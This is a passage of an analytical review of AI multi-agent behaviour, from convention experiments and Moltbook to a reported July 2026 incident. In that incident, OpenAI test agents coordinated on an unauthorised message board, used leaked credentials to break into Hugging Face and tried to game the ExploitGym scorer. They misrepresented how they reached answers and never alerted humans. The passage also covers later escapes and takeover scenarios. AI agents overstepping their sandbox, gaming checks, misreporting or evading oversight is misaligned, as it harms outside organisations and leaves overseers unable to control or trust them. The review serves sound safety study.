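Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave four models pairs of socially loaded words and recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five encounters, 1,365 histories in all. They used these records to simulate large populations, and the simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. Interaction amplified some preferences, created others and reversed a few. Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more the preference shifted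 to "gay". GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

These results make the critical group size look less like a general law. Large groups in the 1,000-agent study could fail to agree, while groups in the naming game nearly always agreed and became more predictable as they grew. Agents in the 1,000-agent study read a long list afresh each time, while those in the naming game remembered a few encounters. A developer who added agents to prevent agreement could get the opposite result.

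Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. Once a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added "committed" agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The letter that usually won in ordinary runs was harder to replace. In groups running Llama 3.1, the other letter was replaced even without committed agents.

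The 2% threshold comes from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where it amounts to a single agent, and these agents remembered only three encounters instead of five. The 67% threshold, from Llama 2, is 16 agents out of 24, which is a majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The thresholds vary so much among models that this human figure is little help in estimating how many compromised agents a network could tolerate.

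### A town where prices stayed put

Other populations have adjusted badly, including one whose members did business with one another. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

The town's businesses took 4.6 times as much money in runs where six tourists arrived every hour as in runs where one arrived every two hours. About 50% more businesses made a sale, and each took three times as much. Human owners would probably raise prices and offer more pay to attract staff. Here, total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could explain, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus whether the town was busy or quiet. The researchers also gave 20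 agents 5,000 Nepalese rupees each, and nearly two weeks later the agents still held 96.7% of the money. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

Language-model agents may still be able to coordinate through prices. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions, but Regmi and colleagues did not test a prompt reminding owners that they could raise wages, and they acknowledge that the menus were sticky by design. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, each seller had to set a price in every round and was told to seek profit. The agents choosing between k and z also had to answer. Whether agents respond to each other may depend less on their ability than on how often they are asked for a decision.

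The agents in the town seldom talked. Between 94% and 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mainly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The researchers chose that limit, so the failure rate doesn't measure the agents' social skill. Still, the agents kept sending invitations even though they received the same plain error message thousands of times.

Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the model changed every outcome they measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes. The ranking of agents by wealth hardly changed over two weeks (a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish) but changed more over 26 weeks (0.75), although only one run lasted that long. Short experiments could therefore easily miss patterns that take months to develop.

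Two further studies had similar results. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that language-model traders in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, converged on the competitive price less well than people do. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents chose between colours, and those running Mistral Large never reached consensus when they could message only their neighbours. Most of them already had the same colour as most of their neighbours, so following the local majority gave them no reason to change.

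### Moltbook and the missing instructions

Researchers designed all these populations and knew every prompt, but Moltbook, the social network that Athni used as evidence for his triage scenario, brought together agents that belonged to many people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that some observers called it a possible "liftoff" moment. Agents posted about their tasks and about "my human", and many took up a religious theme called Crustafarianism. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted over two million registered agents and stated that no human users were in the loop.

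The number of agents registered on Moltbook was a poor guide to how many were active. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the homepage at one point displayed more than 2.8 million agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined 4 million posts and 19 million comments, which came from about 185,000 active agents, less than a tenth of the number displayed.

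Moltbook's network resembles that of a human forum in several respects. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) summarises early studies that found very uneven activity and a few central accounts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found short chains of contact linking agents across the site, but suggested that the site might only imitate social media, without sustained exchange. The resemblance is weak evidence that the agents form a society, because language models learned to write partly from human forums, and upvotes tend to direct attention to a few accounts whether the readers are people or agents.

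Nobody has a good figure for how much of the activity on Moltbook came from human prompting, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't settle the question. Human involvement also varies in degree. An owner might give an agent a personality and leave it alone, tell it to promote a topic, or dictate the post. The active agents averaged about 100 comments each. That is a lot for a person to type as a hoax, but a single standing instruction can produce that many. Several of the best-connected agents listed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) promoted products or cryptocurrency tokens, and such agents could be carrying out their owners' marketing plans even if they wrote every word themselves.

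People could also pose as agents. Registration required an API key, which works like a password for software, and linking the account to a human operator was optional. The security company Wiz called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Form Without Function* (2026) cites Wiz's report on an exposed database that revealed millions of API keys.

The public record of Crustafarianism on Moltbook cannot establish that it was emergent, because three processes would each have left the same burst of similar posts. Agents may have read and imitated each other's posts, which would be mutual adjustment. Agents running the same model may have responded to similar prompts with similar religious prose, which would be correlated behaviour. Or owners may have heard about the joke and told their agents to join in.

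To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the owners' instructions, the model behind each agent and a log of what each agent had read before it posted. Meta, which bought the site in March 2026, could also hide a post from a random half of the agents and compare what the two halves wrote next. This would serve the same purpose as the private stores in the shared-memory experiment. Even then, an agent might be copying popular posts because its owner had told it to. The messages that OpenAI's agents left in a shared cache are easier to interpret because they came from one company's own test environments.

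### From identical agents to hospitals, banks and agencies

A triage agent and a fraud agent have no k or z to agree on, and their tasks and the consequences of a mistake differ. But they can share labels, such as "high risk" or "unreliable address". The majority-following experiments are most relevant where an agent receives several such labels and little else. If the agent also has a case file, the evidence in it would act somewhat like the preference h, so a clear file should protect a claimant from other offices' opinions better than a borderline one.

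Having few organisations offers no protection against coordination. A hospital, a bank and a benefits office form a group of three, far below the 30 agents at which Llama 3 70B stopped agreeing. Limited contact might prevent a single consensus across a country, but the agents running Mistral Large still agreed with most of their neighbours. Offices that exchange data could likewise settle on one practice while another cluster settled on a different one, and a claimant who moved between clusters would get a different decision on the same file.

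The specific thresholds are unlikely to carry over to real deployments, because every group in the majority-following and naming-game experiments ran a single model, while organisations that buy separately may well end up with different ones. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, groups running GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his" over "her", while groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her". It is not yet known how a mixed group would behave. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that many of the economic experiments are limited to two agents and a fixed procedure.

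An agency can test whether its own agent tends to follow the majority before connecting it to other systems. It could give the agent the same case file many times and change only the number of other offices that report a concern, from none to five. If refusals rise with that number even though every report cites the same original analysis, the agent is following the majority. The agency should repeat the test with several made-up histories of past cases, because Llama 3.1's bias towards M appeared only once the agent had past interactions in its memory.

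## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by coordinating OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and nobody had told them to work together. This is the best-documented real case of unplanned coordination, because OpenAI kept records of the agents' actions, messages to each other and reasoning.

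On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

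### From 7 to 13 July

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. An agent proves it has done so by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

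The table combines the two reports' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after a security problem and begins launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | Some agents find a way to leave messages for one another; at about 23:00 one of them starts the main board, and within three hours 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July | A new agent with a large remaining budget takes over the founder's research and starts assigning work to others |
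| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Early in the morning, an agent obtains private files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents switch to the attack; at about 16:00 one of them runs its own commands there |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stop running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack; others carry on |
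| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared related to cyber tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI first connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

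Within hours of starting the board, the agents could work out the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many hoped the attack on Hugging Face would turn up information about that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had. In the evaluation, they also tried to give a false impression of how they had reached their answers.

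Hundreds of agents therefore acted on a mistaken belief that none of them had tested. They relied on the same paper and mostly ran the same model, so their agreement was no better as evidence than one fraud flag copied by three agencies.

### Why the agents began to cooperate

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, although nobody designed them to be. The test's creators put the share at about 30–40%. In OpenAI's own evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. For every 100 tasks that came up, 93 were from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700:

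(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the pattern is fairly clear. An agent that could finish its task had little reason to look around. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board, presumably because they spent longer stuck.

The stuck agents also had a common objective, since any general way of getting past the scorer would help all of them. Each agent passed or failed on its own flag, so none could gain at another's expense, whereas the sellers in the pricing experiments could.

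The agents also all fetched software from one internal service. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see signs of one another there before any of them had tried to communicate.

Finally, the agents were nearly identical. METR noticed that they often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests that this was because the same or similar models were working on similar tasks. The agents also came up with the same ideas separately. Another board had existed for about five hours when the main one appeared, and two agents invented private mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without copying. In the terms used for the hostel case, correlated behaviour brought the agents to the same place, and messages then turned that behaviour into coordination.

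Nobody programmed the July coordination, but OpenAI's training made it more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and were rewarded for work done that way. On 12 May an agent left a note in the shared service asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began finding such notes.

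OpenAI also accidentally ran a version of the test that blocks a channel and changes nothing else. On 6 July, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the shared service, OpenAI installed a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. Agents launched after the restart on 7 July were leaving messages again by the following afternoon. They couldn't read the old messages, though OpenAI says their model had been in training while those messages existed. Closing one channel does not show that agents will stop communicating if they can find another.

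### How hundreds of agents divided the work

The agent that took over the research on 9 July became the board's most prominent organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 48% of the agents on the board.

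But this agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the attackers seem to have joined without orders. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 as mentioning a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

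Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Some experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task unwinnable, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little of their budget left. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". When another volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The volunteers were often giving up less than it seems, because many had concluded that they would fail their task anyway.

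The agents also developed rules. An agent could ask others to hold off using a shared resource, or announce a plan and invite vetoes. One agent could have emailed a researcher to ask for data, but it asked the board for consent first. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied, even though the agents were using the same board to organise a break-in. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work, and some complained about it.

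Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. A few held back from particular actions, and at least one refused to take part. One that continued gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) stresses that none of the agents alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so, and some of the others treated the board as the authority to report to.

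METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so other agents have to learn from what happens next. However, the group did not find a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

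The incident is therefore a partial example of emergent agency, the risk factor for which Hammond and colleagues had no example. The group could do things that no agent could do alone, but its goal was less novel, since each stuck agent was already trying to get past the scorer.

### How far the two reports can be trusted

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had planned for two. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

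OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It withheld some figures, including the exact number of agents it had launched, and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators.

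A more serious weakness is that people read very little of the evidence. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers, do most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case of the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

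These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board's own records. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The scale of the coordination is therefore fairly certain, but the agents' motives are much less so because METR relied on AI-generated summaries and classifications to identify them.

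The transcripts also come only from agents that found the board or were involved in the intrusion. They show what agents did after finding each other, but not how often agents in such a test would find each other. The 1,200 agents on the board would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 2.4% if it launched 50,000.

OpenAI's report covers the months before and the week after the period that METR studied. The two accounts agree on the main events. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on METR's findings and supplied all of METR's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

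OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR says they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. It classified this as the primary motive for about 60% of the 100 agents it examined, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts as the primary motive for about 30%, though it says the two motives were often hard to separate. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would help prevent similar attacks, but agents trying to understand the scorer could have attacked any company that seemed to know something about it.

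OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description may fit the break-in, but it is hard to accept for the coordination, given OpenAI's own account of the preceding months. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in both training and tests. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance in early July.

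### Was it a swarm?

Press coverage and some of the agents used the word "swarm". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would not "swarm" and escape from their test environments. It reported that thousands of agents were on the board, well above METR's figure of about 1,200.

The group only partly fits the word "swarm", which usually suggests a leaderless crowd whose members react to their neighbours. Agents rushed to join the attack on 11 July in that way, but the group also had coordinators, assignments and vetoes. It could still act without its main coordinators. METR identified the eleven most important ones and found that all of them had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, so the fall doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered.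 The remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code the next day, so shutting down the leaders of such a group may slow it without stopping it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is among those most alarmed. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

Others put more weight on how OpenAI scored the test. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, an agent that can't solve its task gets 0 by admitting it, so any chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. If getting caught scored −1 instead,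 cheating would be worthwhile only with a better than even chance of success. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. The scoring explains why an agent would cheat, but not why it would spend its budget helping others to cheat.

Security specialists tend to see the attack as a failure of permissions and isolation. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026 concluded that prompt instructions alone cannot reliably contain agents. OpenAI's preliminary tests seem to conflict with that conclusion, since agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers' agents.

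Both can be right, because a low rate of misbehavior may not be enough when agents share what they find. Suppose 5% of 10,000 agents would attack outside systems, and better instructions cut that to 0.05%. Five agents would still attack. Weak isolation and lenient scoring help to explain why individual agents broke the rules, but the July attack became a joint one because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and the board made them available to hundreds.

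On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. The figure also does not show how many incidents involved more than one agent, which would be more useful for estimating how often agents coordinate.

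The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In its August report, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was still slow to act on a problem it had detected, as it had been in June.

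### One company's agents and everyone else's

The incident shows that unplanned coordination among hundreds of agents can occur outside an experiment designed to look for it. It is much weaker evidence about agents that belong to rival organisations, because in this case one developer had trained all the agents, set them the same kind of task and connected them to the same service. A hospital's billing agent and an insurer's claims agent have opposing goals, and may run on different companies' models, which would be less able to interpret each other's abbreviated messages.

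Some evidence suggests that coordination can extend beyond a single model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a message board that agents running the research model had started. On 19 July, agents running another internal OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Agents from competing organisations did not work together in any of these cases.

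A closer parallel to the July attack would be several organisations renting agents from one supplier. For example, 50 benefits offices might run agents on the same platform, under a rule that requires a document many claimants can't obtain. Every agent would have some files it couldn't close, and a workaround found by one would help them all. The offices might believe they had bought separate systems. Only the supplier would be able to see the agents cooperating, and it could still overlook this, as OpenAI's staff missed the significance of an improvised board even after an alert had led them to it.

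The July attack did not reach a hospital, bank or government office. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it is not known to have coordinated with other agents. California's complaint also lists Australian government websites among its alleged incidents. The Medicare case shows that an agent can end up inside a public health system, and the Hugging Face case shows that agents can organise themselves, but neither is evidence that groups of agents are organising against public services.

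A finding of "no known coordination" is also weak unless someone has examined what the agent read and wrote. An attack by many agents can look to the victim like the work of one. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, yet their reconstruction, as IBTimes UK describes it, refers to "an agent". The evidence that about 700 agents took part was in OpenAI's records.

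## Crises across sectors: written scenarios and the RAND tabletop exercise

A problem in a hospital's software can affect a bank that has no dealings with the hospital, because both may depend on the same power grid or AI supplier, or serve the same people. The July attack on Hugging Face did not spread across sectors, so anyone studying how a crisis might do so has to rely on earlier outages, written scenarios and exercises.

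### Shared grids, suppliers and customers

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that when two networks depend on each other, damage to a few parts of one can do far more harm than if that network stood alone. For example, a power cut can take down the internet, and the loss of the internet can then cause more power cuts. AI could add loops of this kind. If AI controls the water supply that cools a data centre, and runs in that same data centre, a software fault can cut off the cooling that the software needs.

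Organisations that share a supplier can fail together without affecting one another. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers in hospitals, banks, airlines and government offices around the world. No AI agents were involved. This was correlated behaviour, so cutting the data links between a hospital and a bank would not have protected either. Sending the update to a few customers first would have limited the damage.

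A cascade could still follow, since an organisation whose own computers worked might need something from one whose computers didn't. A count of crashed machines measures only the shared dependence, so to measure the cascade, investigators would have to count the organisations that stopped work even though their own machines were fine.

Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that a mistake shared by agents built on one model can look like agreement. This can make it harder to notice than a crashed computer. The mistake may also be broader than it first appears. Kolt and colleagues note that models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively. A bank that finds its coding assistant producing insecure code might therefore have good reason to warn a hospital that uses the same model for triage.

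Organisations that buy different models may still depend on the same cloud providers. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report in *Signals in the Noise* that the most advanced AI reasoning passes through a small number of these providers. They think this helps monitors detect AI that has escaped human control, because there are only a few places to watch. But an outage at one provider could stop many organisations' agents at once. *Signals in the Noise* cites an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

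The third connection runs through people who need several services. Suppose a patient needs her hospital, her bank and the benefits office every day, and each is out of action on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, at least one service will be down on about 3% of days:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

All three will be down on about one day in a million. If they share a supplier and always fail together, she will have trouble on only 1% of days, but all three will be down on those days.

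Whether a shared supplier is worse for her than separate ones depends on whether one service can replace another. If the benefits office can give her cash when her bank card fails, a shared supplier is worse because both services can fail at once. But if losing any one service means missing dialysis, she would probably miss it on fewer days with a shared supplier, because more of the failures would happen at the same time.

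### The production web

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which companies' automated systems gradually stop serving people. It goes through these steps:

1. Companies adopt software that does most of their managers' work. Those that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone outside the group. This is the production web.
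3. They replace their remaining workers, with generous pay-offs, and sell people plentiful cheap goods.
4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. The courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and the goods are cheap.
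6. The companies stop needing people's goodwill. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then varies the details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up. Governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the others relax their rules or lose influence. A faster version takes only a couple of years. Every version ends the same way because companies that produce faster keep outcompeting the rest. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if the person in front wanders off.

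Changing the order of events in a story helps show what its ending depends on. If the ending stays the same, fixing one company's software is unlikely to prevent it. Critch's variations show that the order of automation matters little to his argument. But he wrote all of them, and in each one governments fail to stop the companies, so they don't test whether competition would still prevail if a government acted early.

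The first two steps are the easiest to believe. Hospitals and insurers already buy software partly because the other side has it. The jump from the fifth step to the sixth is much harder to accept, and other AI safety researchers criticized it when the essay came out. They argued that if each company's software did what its owners wanted, it would warn them of the danger and work hard to secure food and air. On this view, the story is really about individual systems that disobey their owners, and it gives little reason to study how companies interact.

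He answers that obedience comes in degrees. An automated chief executive might begin by consulting the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to skip more of them, even though the board would prefer every company to keep them. Each board agrees to a small loss of control, and no board can persuade all the others to stop. These losses can add up. If a system preserved 99.99% of its owners' intentions at each step, almost nothing would remain after a million steps. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, and the critics would expect good software to help its owners do so.

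The two sides also disagree about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose one company spends 5% of its income on human welfare and reinvests the rest, while its rivals spend 1%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the first company will have grown about 6,900-fold:

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

It has lost less than a third of its size relative to its rivals over an enormous period of growth. Competition this weak would leave governments plenty of time to act. Critch replies that ignoring human values may bring a larger advantage early on, in steps too small to alarm regulators. Neither side has measured the advantage. A hospital could measure something close to it by recording how many of its agent's decisions staff review and whether that number falls after an insurer speeds up its own software.

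### The polycrisis model

Bales's threat model, which takes its assumptions about the future as given, describes how disaster could occur without a single process behind it. It claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and greater inequality, and that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone. It also claims that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

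Bales's second claim, that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others, matters most for hospitals, banks and benefits offices. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which leaves the state less able to act. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money. Wealthy people can avoid some of the damage, for example by using a private hospital when an accident closes a public one, so those with the most influence may have the least reason to fix the problem. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

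Suppose, for example, that a cyberattack on either a hospital or a benefits office costs £1 million if security specialists can start work immediately. If both are attacked in the same week and need the same specialists, each attack may last twice as long and cost £2 million. The total would be £4 million, half of it due to the competition for specialists.

Some harms may also feed back into themselves. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, which increases unemployment, which makes people feel alienated and more susceptible to disinformation. If each turn of the loop adds g times as much harm as the turn before, and g is less than 1, the total is the initial harm multiplied by

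1/(1 − g)

At g = 0.5 the harm doubles, and at g = 0.9 it increases tenfold. If g is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody knows g for any of the loops Bales describes.

The AI systems in this model do not need to exchange messages, share a supplier or respond to each other. Problems pass between them through overworked officials and exhausted budgets. A software diagram with every data link between the hospital and the benefits office would therefore not show the connection.

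Bales has reasonable evidence that emergencies can use up a society's capacity. During the Covid pandemic, the British health system had little spare capacity at peak times. But this evidence doesn't show that AI will cause emergencies on that scale, or that several will coincide.

The strongest objection, which Bales raises himself, is that harms can also weaken each other. A dramatic AI accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms. AI might also make government more capable. Bales replies that he is examining futures in which things go badly wrong, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate. This justifies his choice of subject but doesn't show how often harmful interactions would dominate. The July attack had some of the restraining effect he sets aside, since OpenAI tightened its security afterwards, but the alleged escape in September suggests that the effect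 was limited.

The last claim is the most speculative, as Bales acknowledges. He describes three routes from a weakened society to a permanent catastrophe. A few people or states might gain lasting control. Institutions might hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for human welfare, such as GDP. Or AI agents might seize power, which would be easier if society could no longer organise a response. The first route contradicts his assumption that no single actor will dominate the world, but he means his assumptions to describe only the starting point.

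The intermediate steps of the argument are useful even if none of these routes leads to extinction. A health department could ask which emergencies would need the same staff as a failure at the benefits office, without taking a view on humanity's long-term potential.

### Four runs of the Robot Insurgency

A written scenario can show how a crisis might develop, but the author decides what everyone in it does. In a tabletop exercise, participants play the decision-makers and discuss what to do as the scenario unfolds. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, describe four runs of one such exercise, Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. RAND published the results in October.

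Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the US President. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run was designed to last two hours and required no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate with people, and their motives are unknown.

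The four groups had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had only officials, 11 in all, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. They list no health or welfare department, although participants in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as health care, finance and food.

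### Why attribution shaped the response

All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who had launched the attack. Their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
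| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking it for close cooperation on network security. If they guessed wrong, they could drive away the partner they needed most.

They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Kolt and colleagues offer another reason for such measures, which is that when a failure spreads quickly, early action may work best even though officials know little, as with lockdowns at the start of a pandemic. If officials wait until they can reliably identify who is responsible,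 they may act too late.

The participants couldn't determine several other things:

- whether more attacks were coming, a doubt that pushed them towards more aggressive action;
- whether the attack was an accident or deliberate;
- which machines were most vulnerable, and whether the government could shut down only those;
- which infrastructure to disconnect first (they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors);
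- what the emergency measures would do to the economy and society;
- what the agent in the second turn wanted, and how to communicate with it.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the concern about attribution, because the evidence of how many agents took part was in OpenAI's records. The RAND participants likewise expected the government to need information from the owners and operators of affected networks.

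But the July attack suggests that there may be no simple answer to who is behind an attack, since the agents belonged to a company that had not ordered it. RAND's participants wanted a psychological analysis of the rogue agent's intentions. Such an analysis could mislead them if many agents had fallen into a common pattern. It would not help in the hostel case, because none of the systems intended to cut the woman off.

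### What a tabletop can test

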